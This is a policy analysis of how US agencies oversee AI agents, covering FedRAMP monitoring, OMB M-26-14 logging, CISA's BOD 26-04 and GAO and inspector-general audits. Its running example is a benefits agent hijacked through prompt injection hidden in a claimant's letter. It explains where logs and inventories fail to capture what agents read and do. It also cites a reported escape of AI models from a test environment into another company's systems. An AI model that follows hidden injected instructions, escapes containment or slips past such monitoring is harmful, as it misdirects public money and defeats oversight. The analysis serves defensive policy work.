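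Under FedRAMP's new rules, suppliers have as little as 15 minutes to report certain security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Suppliers must also adopt new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026, a date FedRAMP (2026) chose to match a CISA directive.

This arrangement, which FedRAMP calls *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring*, lets many agencies examine the same evidence. If an agency finds a problem so serious that it would probably withdraw its approval, it must tell FedRAMP, which can raise it with the supplier. But FedRAMP only recommends that agencies read each quarterly report, so a reported problem could go unnoticed for months if every agency assumed that another had read the report.

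Agencies must also send FedRAMP a copy of each approval for a system that uses a certified service. In principle, this gives the government a central record of which agencies depend on which suppliers. The record is incomplete, since FedRAMP said in November that it lacked the data to show how widely agencies were using services from the 20x pilot. Agencies also don't have to state in an approval letter how many agents an office runs or what each is allowed to do.

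### The test of whether suppliers answer

Shared monitoring fails if suppliers don't read urgent messages. In 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact suppliers about an emergency directive from CISA, but many messages never reached them because the suppliers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. In response, FedRAMP required every supplier to keep a working security inbox, which FedRAMP tests each quarter.

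In the first test, in March 2026, FedRAMP sent messages about 635 services. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that suppliers replied for 80 per cent of them and that 93 per cent of those replies arrived on time, so about three-quarters of services (0.80 × 0.93) passed both parts of the test. Suppliers replied for 88 per cent of high-impact services. Moderate-impact services, the largest group, had the lowest reply rate, at 77 per cent.

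By July the grace period had ended, and suppliers that failed the test could lose their certificates. This time, FedRAMP (2026) received replies for 652 services, or 99 per cent, and named the ten that had not answered. Seven of the ten were Class C services. FedRAMP gave their suppliers until 4 August to submit a plan for correcting the problem, or it would revoke the certificates the next day. It started another test on 3 December.

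The threat of losing a certificate probably explains much of the improvement, but in July FedRAMP also sent several reminders, searched its files for other contacts and asked agencies to help reach suppliers that had not replied. The 99 per cent also includes some late replies. The test measures only whether suppliers answer messages, and one that answers within minutes could still run an insecure agent. It still shows that a small central team can check more than 600 services every quarter if the measure is simple and failure has consequences, but FedRAMP has no equivalent test for hijacking.

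### What the agency still has to monitor

Before an office uses a certified service, it has to approve its own system, including how it will use the service. FedRAMP certifies what the supplier offers, while the agency accepts the risk from the information it processes, the settings it chooses and the other systems it connects. The table applies this division of responsibility to the benefits agent.

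| Problem | What FedRAMP's rules provide | What the office has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The office lets the agent search the whole tax database | The supplier provides a guide to secure settings, which the office must review and use | Limit the agent's access and review it regularly |
| The office connects an outside translation tool | The supplier documents third parties in its own service, not tools that the office adds | Assess the tool and monitor what the agent sends to it |
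| The supplier adds a new model | The supplier usually gives notice within 10 business days afterwards | Repeat the hijacking tests |
| Caseworkers install an agent on their own computers | Nothing, if the supplier does not manage the software as part of a cloud service | Assess and monitor the software itself |
| A doctored letter misleads the model | Indicators that cover access and logs but not prompt injection | Test the agent and limit the damage it can do |

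FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* tells agencies not to expect FedRAMP or other agencies to monitor their systems for them. Agencies have to review logs, manage accounts and check their own settings, and separate federal rules govern which logs they must keep. FedRAMP says that GAO and inspectors general commonly criticise agencies for failing to monitor their cloud services, and it cites a March 2026 report from the inspectors general's council that describes many such failures.

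The Consolidated Rules also forbid agencies to require more security information from a supplier than FedRAMP's rules call for, unless the agency head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). Without this limit, every department could send its own questionnaire, and suppliers would again have to answer the same questions dozens of times.

However, the rule makes it harder to get evidence about agents through contracts, because a benefits office that wants a certified supplier's hijacking rate may first need a senior official's approval. The office would have a strong case, because its agent pays out public money and FedRAMP's indicators do not cover prompt injection. It could also test the agent in its own system, but if every agency tests separately, agencies lose much of the benefit of a shared certificate. FedRAMP could avoid this by adding a hijacking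 test to its requirements and sharing the results with every customer.

### Speed, automation and scrutiny

FedRAMP tested its new approach in two pilots before opening 20x to everyone. The first ran from April to September 2025 and tested whether automated checks could replace written descriptions of security. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, suppliers made 26 complete submissions, ranging from excellent to "terribly confusing". The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and applied more demanding checks at the moderate level. It was open only to priority AI services, certain products that agencies critically needed, and suppliers that had passed the first pilot. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, approved the first group on 6 March and had approved six more suppliers by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026).

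A major argument for automation is that it can catch mistakes sooner. An automated check can find an exposed server on the day the mistake happens, instead of at the next annual assessment. FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that its indicators could show a service's security status in near real time.

Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, has argued that companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to federal agencies. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) connects this warning to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. If attacks can move faster than people can respond, a supplier that relies on monthly scans and yearly paperwork will often respond too late.

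A faster process also gives agencies more choice. FedRAMP certified fewer than 350 services in the ten years to mid-2024 and now hopes to certify thousands. If the approved list lacks a good AI service, staff may turn to one that nobody has assessed.

But automated checks can only find what their designers thought to look for. Suppliers largely design their own checks, and a second check adds little if it makes the same mistake as the first. FedRAMP has also removed most of the specific settings it used to prescribe, and it encourages suppliers to set their own and compete on quality. This lets good security teams improve on a standard checklist, but it also makes services harder to compare and lets weak suppliers choose measures they know they will pass.

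Independent assessors are supposed to catch this, but those in the second pilot were unsure how deep or broad their testing should be. FedRAMP acknowledged that they needed more guidance. It also wants assessors to work closely with suppliers, and maintains that this does not weaken their independence as long as they keep enough distance to challenge a supplier's claims. This may be right, but the supplier chooses the assessor and could favour one that asks fewer questions.

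FedRAMP has had trouble keeping up with its workload. It finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 submissions during the first pilot, which it attributed to unexpected demand. A government shutdown from 1 October to mid-November then interrupted the remaining reviews. In April 2026, it was preparing to recruit cybersecurity staff for terms limited to two years. Short terms can bring in people with current skills, but they leave just as they get to know the suppliers well. If the number of certified services grows from several hundred to thousands, FedRAMP will have to rely even more on automated checks and private assessors.

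FedRAMP gives AI services priority, which has put particular pressure on the process. In December 2025, FedRAMP (2025) announced that it would itself assess the first three priority AI services, a job it had always left to outside assessors. It said the White House budget office expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly, and it offered to take agencies through the evidence in person. Government staff have no commercial reason to please a supplier, so they might be stricter than a private firm. But FedRAMP was examining the services while under pressure to approve them quickly, and there was no outside assessor to disagree with it. FedRAMP's current rules still allow this for priority services but describe it as "extremely rare".

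The pilots don't show whether the faster process is also safer. FedRAMP's accounts of them describe how many suppliers took part and what they thought of the process, but don't compare the flaws found through the old and new routes. One way to find out would be to have testers attack a random sample of services from each route and publish how often the attacks succeed.

### A separate approach for defence

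Congress has asked for rules that deal more directly with the AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for its AI suppliers. The framework has to address dangers such as model tampering, poisoned training data and theft, and it builds on the cybersecurity rules that defence contractors already follow. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI security.

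FedRAMP assesses a cloud service whether or not it contains AI, and its certificate does not cover a model that an agency installs on its own computers. The defence framework applies to AI however the department obtains it, so it could cover both cloud services and installed models. It could also require a supplier to show how well its agent resists hijacking. A civilian agency may demand this from a certified supplier only if it can justify the request. But the act leaves the detailed requirements to the department, and they will bind a supplier only when they appear in its contract. Under a framework aimed at suppliers, the department would also still have to monitor the permissions that its own staff give to agents.

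## Logging rules and binding directives for US civilian agencies

An office that rents a certified cloud service still has to keep and review its own logs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the logging rules for US civilian agencies, and CISA advises them on how to follow the rules. CISA can also issue binding operational directives that order agencies to fix security weaknesses. OMB and CISA both replaced important rules in 2026, and both cited attackers' use of AI. The new rules deal less fully with the agents that agencies run themselves.

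### What agencies must log

OMB's memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (22 May 2026), contains the current rules. It gives agencies two aims. One is continuous event monitoring, which means watching the network in real time so that staff can spot an intruder and act. The other is "threat hunting, investigation, response, and forensics", which means working out what an intruder did and repairing the damage. In the benefits office, an alert that the agent had changed forty bank accounts overnight would be part of monitoring, and finding the letter that caused the changes would be part of an investigation.

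At a minimum, an agency's logs must help it to determine:

- which identity performed an operation
- which network addresses a connection ran between
- which records someone opened, changed or destroyed
- which actions changed an account's privileges
- how an attacker got in and moved between systems
- how much data an incident affected, and of what type

The full list also includes changes to equipment, known signs of attack, and unusual behaviour by systems or users. Staff must be able to search the logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. The logs may stay in different places as long as the agency's main security operations centre can readily access them.

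If a thief stole the benefits agent's key, these logs would probably show an unfamiliar network address and the records the thief opened. The doctored letter is harder to trace, because the logs would show that the agent's account changed the bank details at two in the morning but might not include the text the agent had read. An agency could interpret its duty to determine how an attacker got in as requiring it to keep that text, but OMB doesn't explicitly say so. OMB mentions AI only as something attackers use and as a tool for analysing logs.

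The rules apply to every information system that an agency owns or operates, or that others operate on its behalf. They exempt national security systems and certain systems of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. A civilian office and a military office could therefore run the same agent under different logging rules.

### Who can demand the logs

After a known or suspected compromise of a federal network, M-26-14 requires agencies to give relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. Agencies must meet the deadline in the request "to the greatest extent practicable". The memo gives CISA no general right to read agencies' logs.

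OMB does not limit this duty to the agency that was attacked. After one department confirmed an attack by doctored letter, CISA could apparently ask other departments for logs that might show the same letter. This would partly solve the problem of a central agency learning about attacks only when someone voluntarily reports them.

The power depends on a "compromise", a term the memorandum does not define. If the benefits agent split a large award into small ones on its own, with no intruder involved, the office could argue that nobody had compromised its network. CISA would then have to rely on the office's cooperation. Tax and medical records may also have their own legal protections. CISA and the FBI must then follow the procedures that apply to the data or agree on a lawful alternative with the agency, which could slow an urgent investigation.

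### What CISA's guidance adds for agents

OMB gave CISA 90 days to publish a Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to designing an agency's logging. CISA published it on 20 August, the last day allowed. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guide covers how agencies should collect, store, protect and check their logs, and that CISA has also supplied a template for the logging plan each agency must write.

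Unlike the memorandum, the guide covers agents. Barmettler (2026) writes in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that agencies should log users' prompts, system prompts, the model's outputs, the agent's decisions and actions, and "model lineage", a history of the model. The logs should contain enough context to distinguish normal behaviour from prompt manipulation. Barmettler's company, Swish, sells assessments of agencies' readiness for M-26-14, so it benefits if the requirements look demanding, but the list is specific enough to check against CISA's published guide.

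These records would make the doctored letter much easier to investigate. If the logged prompt included the letter's text, an official could find the hidden line and search for it in other claims. The model's history could show whether the wrong payments began when the supplier introduced a new version. The office would need the supplier's help with this, because FedRAMP's rules may not require formal notice of every update.

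CISA also warns agencies that a log is not necessarily useful just because it reaches the security centre. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* explains that the data may arrive too late, lack important details or carry unreliable timestamps. A summary can also leave out what an investigator needs. The log entry "agent processed document" would confirm that the agent was running, but would not reveal an instruction hidden in the document.

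Privacy rules may make this worse. Barmettler notes that the guide tells agencies to apply data minimisation and redaction in a controlled way. This is sensible for files that contain diagnoses, but a filter that automatically removes bank details could also remove the attacker's account number from the logged letter. An office could keep the original in a restricted store and give most analysts a redacted copy.

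Agencies may use AI to search all these logs. According to Help Net Security, CISA treats an AI system's findings as derived data that must remain linked to the original records, and it wants people to review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. For example, if an AI monitor concludes that a claimant sent a doctored letter, a caseworker should look at the letter before the office stops the claimant's payments.

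How strictly the guide binds agencies is less clear. OMB requires them to adhere to it, but Barmettler describes it as a framework for making decisions, not a set of mandatory technologies. Each agency sets out its choices in its logging plan, which largely determines how much anyone will record about the agency's AI agents.

### Five levels of maturity

OMB grades the logging of each information system from level 0 to level 4. A system that falls short of level 1 on any element is at level 0 for that element. The thresholds for the other levels are:

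| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: share of assets listed | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
| Coverage: share of listed assets with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Alerts: share of baseline requirements with useful alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| Retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Also searchable for 3 months | Also searchable for 6 months |
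| Log management | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Also encrypted in transit and checked for alterations | Access only when needed, with permissions under regular review |

The weakest element sets the overall level:

maturity level = min(inventory, coverage, alerts, retention, log management)

By contrast, the highest of three ratings sets the FIPS 199 impact level. This is cautious because it assumes the worst about the harm a failure could do. Letting the lowest result set the grade is also cautious, because it prevents an agency from using a strong result to hide a weak one.

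Suppose the benefits office has listed 96 per cent of its system's assets and updates the list daily, which meets level 4. It has the required logs for 91 per cent of the listed assets, which meets level 3, but useful alerts for only 60 per cent of the baseline requirements, which meets level 2. If retention and log management are at level 2 or above, the system as a whole is at level 2. Even if the office listed every asset, it would have to improve its alerts to raise that grade.

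The percentages also overstate coverage, because the second counts only assets already on the list. In the example, the office has logs for 91 per cent of 96 per cent, or about 87 per cent of all its assets. A system that just meets both level 3 thresholds has logs for 81 per cent of its assets (0.90 × 0.90), and one that just meets both level 1 thresholds has logs for 35 per cent.

A system can earn a good grade without complying with the whole memorandum. Barmettler points out that level 3 requires three months of searchable logs, while the baseline requires six. If a doctored letter arrived in January and a claimant noticed a missing payment in May, an office that had planned only for level 3 might have to restore the January logs before it could search them. Barmettler advises agencies to design their systems for the baseline.

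The alerts have a similar gap. The baseline calls for automated alerts on all ten of its other listed activities, but a system needs to cover only 70 per cent of the requirements to reach level 3. If an agency gave each activity equal weight, it could reach that level without alerts for changed records, new privileges or unusual behaviour, three of the alerts that would be most useful for catching a hijacked agent.

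The deadlines run from the date of CISA's guide. Agencies had to submit their logging plans to OMB and CISA by 18 November 2026. They must reach at least level 1 by 18 December, level 2 by 16 February 2027 and level 3 by 6 July 2027. CISA must review the guide at least once a year, and each new version gives agencies 30 days to update their plans and 120 days to return to level 3. If CISA learned of a new type of attack on AI agents, it could therefore require agencies to change what they record within a few months.

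Agencies grade themselves and report the percentage of their systems at each level. OMB might therefore learn that 95 per cent of a department's systems had reached level 3, but not whether the benefits agent was among them. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the plans or the grades, so outside checks depend mainly on auditors.

### Whether an agent counts as an asset

All these percentages depend on what an agency lists in its inventory. OMB mentions hardware and software, including connected devices and industrial equipment, but not agents. An agent that the benefits office installed on its own server would be software and would belong in the inventory.

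An agent inside a purchased service is harder to classify. OMB's rules cover systems that a supplier operates on an agency's behalf, so the service should normally be in scope. But the office might list the service as a single asset however many agents it had created there. If the supplier added an agent to software that the office already used, the inventory might not change.

Paul Loeffler, who works for the software company JetStream Security, argues in *Make the AI Agent a Reportable Asset* that an agent that has credentials and access to data and can act on other systems is a cybersecurity asset "by any practical definition". Under the proposal, agencies would report their agents through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a CISA programme in which agency dashboards send data on hardware and software to a federal dashboard. JetStream sells tools for listing and controlling agents,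 so it would profit from such a rule. But it is hard to dispute Loeffler's main observation that a team can set up an agent in an afternoon without asking a security official, whereas connecting two ordinary systems usually requires formal approval.

An agency could score well without monitoring what its agents do. Suppose the benefits system has 500 assets. The office has listed 480 of them and has the required logs for 437 of those, about 91 per cent. It improves its alerts, retention and log management, and the system reaches level 3. Staff then create twelve agents inside a case management service. The inventory lists that service as one asset, and the service sends the security centre only a record of who signed in. The system stays at level 3 even though nobody in the office can see what the agents read or did.

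A strict logging plan would not necessarily change the grade. If the plan required logs of every agent's prompts and tool calls, the office would have to count the service as an asset without the required logs. Coverage would fall from 437 to 436 of the 480 listed assets, or 90.8 per cent, which still meets level 3. The scale gives a service that pays out public money the same weight as a printer. OMB tells CISA to emphasise high-impact systems and "high value assets" in its guidance on priorities, but this doesn't affect how an agency calculates the percentages.

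An overseer could get a more useful figure if agencies counted agents separately. The benefits office would report how many agents it runs, what each can change, and how many send complete records to the security centre. Agencies could add this to their logging plans without waiting for OMB to revise the scale, and CISA could request it in the template.

### Why OMB replaced the old rules

Agencies have struggled with logging targets before. OMB issued *M-21-31* in 2021, after attackers entered government networks through SolarWinds software updates. The memo set four logging tiers, EL0 to EL3, and required agencies to reach the top tier by August 2023. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites GAO's finding that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline. The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat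 information.

Some of the old requirements were also a questionable use of money. Agencies had to keep copies of network traffic, known as packet capture, for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reported that agencies were unlikely to discover a breach that quickly, so the copies were not always worth their cost. CISA had already advised agencies to start with their most valuable systems. When OMB repealed M-21-31 in May 2026, it said the old rules had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies.

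That is a good reason to collect less, particularly as AI agents produce huge and repetitive logs. But after agencies missed the deadline, GAO warned in 2023 that the government's ability to detect and investigate attacks would remain constrained until they met all the requirements. OMB has instead withdrawn some of those requirements. It has also changed the grading scale, so a rise in agencies' grades will not measure how much their logging has improved since 2023.

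Shorter retention could also make slow attacks on agents harder to investigate. If a doctored letter planted a false note in the benefits agent's memory, the note might still affect decisions 18 months later. By then the office could have deleted the record of the letter without violating M-26-14. The office could avoid this by keeping the source of each note for as long as the agent keeps the note.

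M-26-14 does not directly address the staff shortage, and its timetable is tight. Agencies that missed the top tier under the old rules have less than 14 months from its date to reach level 3. More selective logging will save some work, but agencies also have to write plans, build inventories that update daily and adjust their alerts. Some may be tempted to meet the percentages first and postpone the harder task of recording what AI agents do.

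### How a binding directive works

M-26-14 sets general rules for logging. When a specific weakness needs faster attention, CISA can issue a binding operational directive. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that Congress has authorised the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, to issue compulsory directions that put OMB's security policies into effect. Federal law requires agencies to comply. The exemptions for national security, military and intelligence systems are similar to those in M-26-14.

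President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to release binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian systems. It directed the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems to take separate action. The order is mostly about using AI for defence and preparing for attacks by people who have powerful models. It mentions AI agents only once, in a passage on criminals who use them to gain unlawful access to data.

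CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days later. The directive sets deadlines for fixing software flaws that have a number in the public register of known vulnerabilities. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
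- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency mainly has to work out which of its systems are exposed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the deadlines range from 3 to 60 days and that the least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade.

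For example, suppose the web form that claimants use to upload their letters has a flaw. The form is public, criminals are already exploiting the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them total control of the server. The office would have three days to fix it. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that these are calendar days. If the period began on a Friday, the office would have to finish by Monday.

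The office would also have to carry out "forensic triage", a quick check for signs that an attacker had already got in. Under CISA's accompanying guidance, as described by Inside Privacy, staff should identify an urgent case within two hours, save evidence from the computer's memory before they install the fix, and produce a report within three days. They need to save the evidence first because restarting a computer erases its memory. In the benefits office, restarting too soon could also destroy the only copy of what the agent had been reading, unless the office had already logged it.

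Agencies must adopt these deadlines by 7 December 2026. Lawyers at Wiley Rein call them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They point out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no fix yet, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to its catalogue. In both cases an agency may have to disconnect the system or restrict what it can do. For example, an agency could withdraw an AI agent's permission to make payments but let it keep sorting letters.

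The directive also covers cloud services. IANS Research objects that it makes each agency responsible for the deadlines even when a service has a FedRAMP certificate, which seems to undercut the purpose of a shared certificate. The directive binds contractors only if their contracts say so, but agencies must review those contracts. FedRAMP has partly eased the difficulty by setting a matching deadline for suppliers.

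### Where the directive misses agents

BOD 26-04 would help protect the ordinary software around an agent, such as its web server and the program that opens uploaded files. A supplier can also assign a number to a specific flaw in an agent product and release a fix. But an office could meet every deadline and still have two problems: there is no patch for a language model's general tendency to follow instructions hidden in text, and the register has no entry for an agency's decision to let its agent search the whole tax database.

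The test for public exposure also fits AI agents poorly. Inside Privacy describes the exposed assets that agencies must tag as those reachable from outside the agency's network at an internet address. The benefits agent could run on an internal server that no outsider can connect to, so it might not count as exposed even though anyone can send it a letter. If the program it uses to open documents had a flaw, a criminal could exploit it through a claim form, while the office gave the repair a later deadline because the server was internal. For agents, the test should also cover whether the public can supply the material they read.

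CISA could address these gaps with a directive on agents. Loeffler proposes that the directive require agencies to keep a continuous inventory of agents, approve the design of each workflow before use, compare the agents' behaviour with that design, and link every action to an accountable identity with only the access it needs. Edwards notes that CISA has already ordered agencies to list unsupported devices at the edge of their networks and remove them. A first directive on agents could require the same for agents that have no owner or that nobody has reviewed since launch. This would be easier to enforce than a general order to make agents secure, because CISA could check the list against network records.

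### CISA's powers and its staff

CISA has considerable legal powers but few ways to punish an agency that ignores them. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that a 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress on known exploited flaws but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. CISA's (2026) announcement of the new directive lists actions for agencies but does not mention penalties. FedRAMP can revoke a supplier's certificate, but CISA has no equivalent power over a government agency.

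According to IANS Research, many agencies had also blocked the internet addresses that CISA uses to scan their systems from outside. BOD 26-04 requires them to remove the blocks immediately and confirm their public addresses every quarter. Agencies that do not report automatically to the federal dashboard must tell CISA every seven days which of their assets the public can reach. These measures should make it harder to overlook an exposed server, but an outside scan cannot show which permissions an AI agent holds or how it responds to a doctored letter.

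CISA must do this work with a depleted staff. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts and had scheduled a yearlong review of its capabilities. In August, it had an acting director and an acting head of cybersecurity.

Meanwhile, CISA's duties have grown. Under M-26-14, it receives agencies' logging plans and gives them technical support. Executive Order 14409 also assigns it to a clearinghouse for software flaws, alongside the Treasury and the National Security Agency. The same order directs CISA to work on a process for assessing the hacking abilities of advanced models. It also expands a hiring programme for government cybersecurity specialists, which may eventually help, but recruits will take time to learn agencies' systems.

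Despite the cuts, CISA wrote rules quickly. It released BOD 26-04 well within the president's deadline and the logging guide on the last day OMB allowed. Once CISA has published answers to the questions about a flaw, every agency can use them, and one team can scan many networks. Checking AI agents takes much more work for each office, because someone has to read the logging plan, ask which agents it leaves out and judge whether the records could be used in an investigation.

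CISA could make this manageable by checking a sample. It might select twenty systems that use agents, choose one recent action in each and ask the agency to reconstruct it from the logs within a day. The benefits office would have to produce the letter, the agent's decision, the request to the payment system and any human approval. A failure would reveal a gap that the maturity level did not show. M-26-14 lets CISA demand logs only when there is a known or suspected compromise, so agencies would have to agree to this exercise, or CISA would have to require it in a new directive.

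## Audits by the US Government Accountability Office and inspectors general

GAO and inspectors general have broad legal rights to see agency records. They do not have to wait for a known or suspected compromise, as CISA must before it can demand an agency's logs. GAO works for Congress and can compare many agencies at once, as it did when it counted how many had missed their logging deadline. Inspectors general work inside individual agencies but are independent of the managers they examine, and they report to Congress and the public every six months. Neither GAO nor inspectors general can order an agency to fix anything, so they publish findings and recommendations and later check whether the agency has acted.

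### How an inspector general grades an agency

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year. The inspector general does the work or hires an outside auditor. Evaluators must test a representative subset of the agency's systems, so a large department could receive its grade without the evaluators examining the system that runs its AI benefits agent.

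The grading criteria are in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which OMB developed with the inspectors general's council. Evaluators answer 20 core questions every year, along with five supplementary ones in 2025, and give each answer a maturity level:

- **Level 1, ad hoc:** the agency has no formal policy and reacts to events.
- **Level 2, defined:** it has a written policy but does not apply it consistently.
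- **Level 3, consistently implemented:** it applies the policy but does not measure how well it works.
- **Level 4, managed and measurable:** it measures the results and uses them to make changes.
- **Level 5, optimized:** it applies the policy as a matter of routine and regularly updates it as threats change.

OMB regards level 4 as effective. Evaluators average the levels within each of six areas and then across the areas. An inspector general may still call an agency's security effective if the average is below 4. The inspector general can consider the agency's risks, recent incidents and the results of other tests.

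The Treasury's Office of Inspector General hired an accounting firm, RMA Associates, to evaluate security at the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, a small federal body that funds environmental restoration after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) gives the results for the year to 31 March 2026. The council averaged 4.5 for governance, 4.33 for detection, 4.13 for protection, 3.67 for identifying assets and risks, and 3.5 for both response and recovery. RMA put it at level 4 overall and rated it effective in all six areas, including the three where it averaged less than 4.

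An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a department reaches level 4 on every core question except the one about powerful accounts, where it gets level 1 because several agents share a key that nobody has reviewed. That is one of eight core questions on protection, so the department averages 3.63 for that area:

(7 × 4 + 1) / 8 ≈ 3.63

With level 4 in the other five areas, the department's overall average is 3.94. RMA calculated 3.82 for the council's core questions, so an inspector general could plausibly call this department effective too. Evaluators have to explain every rating below level 4, so the shared key would probably appear in their comments but not in the overall grade. On OMB's logging scale, by contrast, the lowest result determines the grade.

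In 2025, OMB also tested a weighted score that counted certain basic questions twice, including those on inventories of systems and software. An agency that did not know which systems it had would therefore lose more points than under an unweighted score.

### Criteria that leave out agents

None of the questions on governance, suppliers, inventories or access mentions AI or agents. Some of them could still cover an agent by implication:

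| What evaluators assess | What they could find out about the benefits agent | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory of systems, including cloud services and connections | Its links to the tax database and the payment system | Twelve agents inside one listed cloud service |
| The inventory of software and licences | That the office has installed an agent | An agent that a supplier adds to existing software |
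| Least privilege, logs and reviews for powerful accounts | Who approved its access and when they last reviewed it | An agent whose account the office does not class as powerful |
| Evidence that suppliers meet security requirements | Whether the supplier has had an audit | How often doctored letters succeed |

OMB had planned to re-evaluate the questions for fiscal year 2026, but Treasury OIG reports that OMB and the inspectors general's council told evaluators in March 2026 to reuse the 2025 version. One question in that version is already out of date because, to reach level 4 on powerful accounts, an agency must meet a logging tier from M-21-31, the memorandum that OMB repealed in May. OMB will have to revise that question and could add one about agents at the same time. Evaluators could ask how many agents can change records or make payments, and what share of those agents had their permissions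 reviewed in the past three months.

### What auditors have found about AI

The most detailed recent findings come from the Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG). Its *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. The department had put 73 of them into operation without an "authorization to operate", a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's risks. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so only seven of the 82 uses (9 per cent) had both the authorization and the documents.

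The inspectors also selected eight uses that seemed likely to count as high-impact and found that the department's technology office had not performed or documented the required reviews. They chose the eight by judgement, so the result cannot show how common the problem is across the department.

The USDA had met four of the seven OMB requirements that its Office of Inspector General (OIG) checked. It had appointed a chief AI officer and published a compliance plan, a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its policies to cover AI, written a policy on generative AI or put in place the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The OIG concluded that the department had prioritized adopting AI over securing it.

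A missing authorisation means that no senior official had formally accepted the system's risk, though the system may still be secure. The 73 uses were also missing from the department's security tracking tool, so a security team relying on it would not have known to check them. The inspection covered all kinds of AI, not just agents.

The inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department compiled it by asking staff once a year to report their own uses of AI. In response, the department planned to introduce a checklist for identifying AI in every technology purchase. The checklist would catch new agents that the department bought, but not agents that staff created in software they already had. The department also intends, by the end of December 2026, to have a process for reviewing approved systems when someone adds AI to them, which should help catch those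 agents if staff report the change.

Other agencies have similar problems with their inventories. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish one every year, but FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first until March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that the agency's inventory did not always contain good-quality information. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included checking the quality of entries and clarifying which uses staff must report. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO had recommended that 15 add required information to their inventories.

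These lists are becoming harder to maintain. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies' use of generative AI increased ninefold between 2023 and 2024. Some departments also have no one clearly in charge of the problem. MeriTalk reports that in December 2025 the Energy Department's inspector general found no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity.

Most of these findings are about records and approvals, but auditors can also investigate what a user was able to do inside a system. FedScoop describes a GAO audit of two associates of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, who had access to Treasury payment systems in early 2025. GAO found that the two had broken several security rules and that the agency's own controls were inadequate. Auditors could similarly examine which payment records the benefits agent could open, what it did with them,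 and who approved its access.

### GAO's assessment of AI and cybersecurity

GAO's main publication on this subject in 2026, *AI and Cybersecurity*, was released in November. It is mainly about how attackers and defenders use AI, not about the security of agencies' own agents. GAO reviewed research, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. In one of the publication's examples, from June 2026, an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and find ways to avoid detection.

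The experts told GAO that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing how well generative AI attacks or defends systems. If an agency bought an agent to block intrusions, neither its security team nor an inspector general would have an agreed standard for judging whether it worked.

GAO lists 16 options for policymakers to consider, not recommendations to particular agencies. Several would limit the agents that defenders use. Agencies could require a person to authorise an agent's most consequential security actions, or keep a rule-based system ready in case the AI failed. They could also bar autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs from consequential functions until someone had certified it. Another option is more research on agent identity, which would also help a benefits office that wanted to replace a shared key.

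A government could apply the same limits to agents that make payments, although a certificate would go out of date as attacks improved.

### Why yearly audits come late

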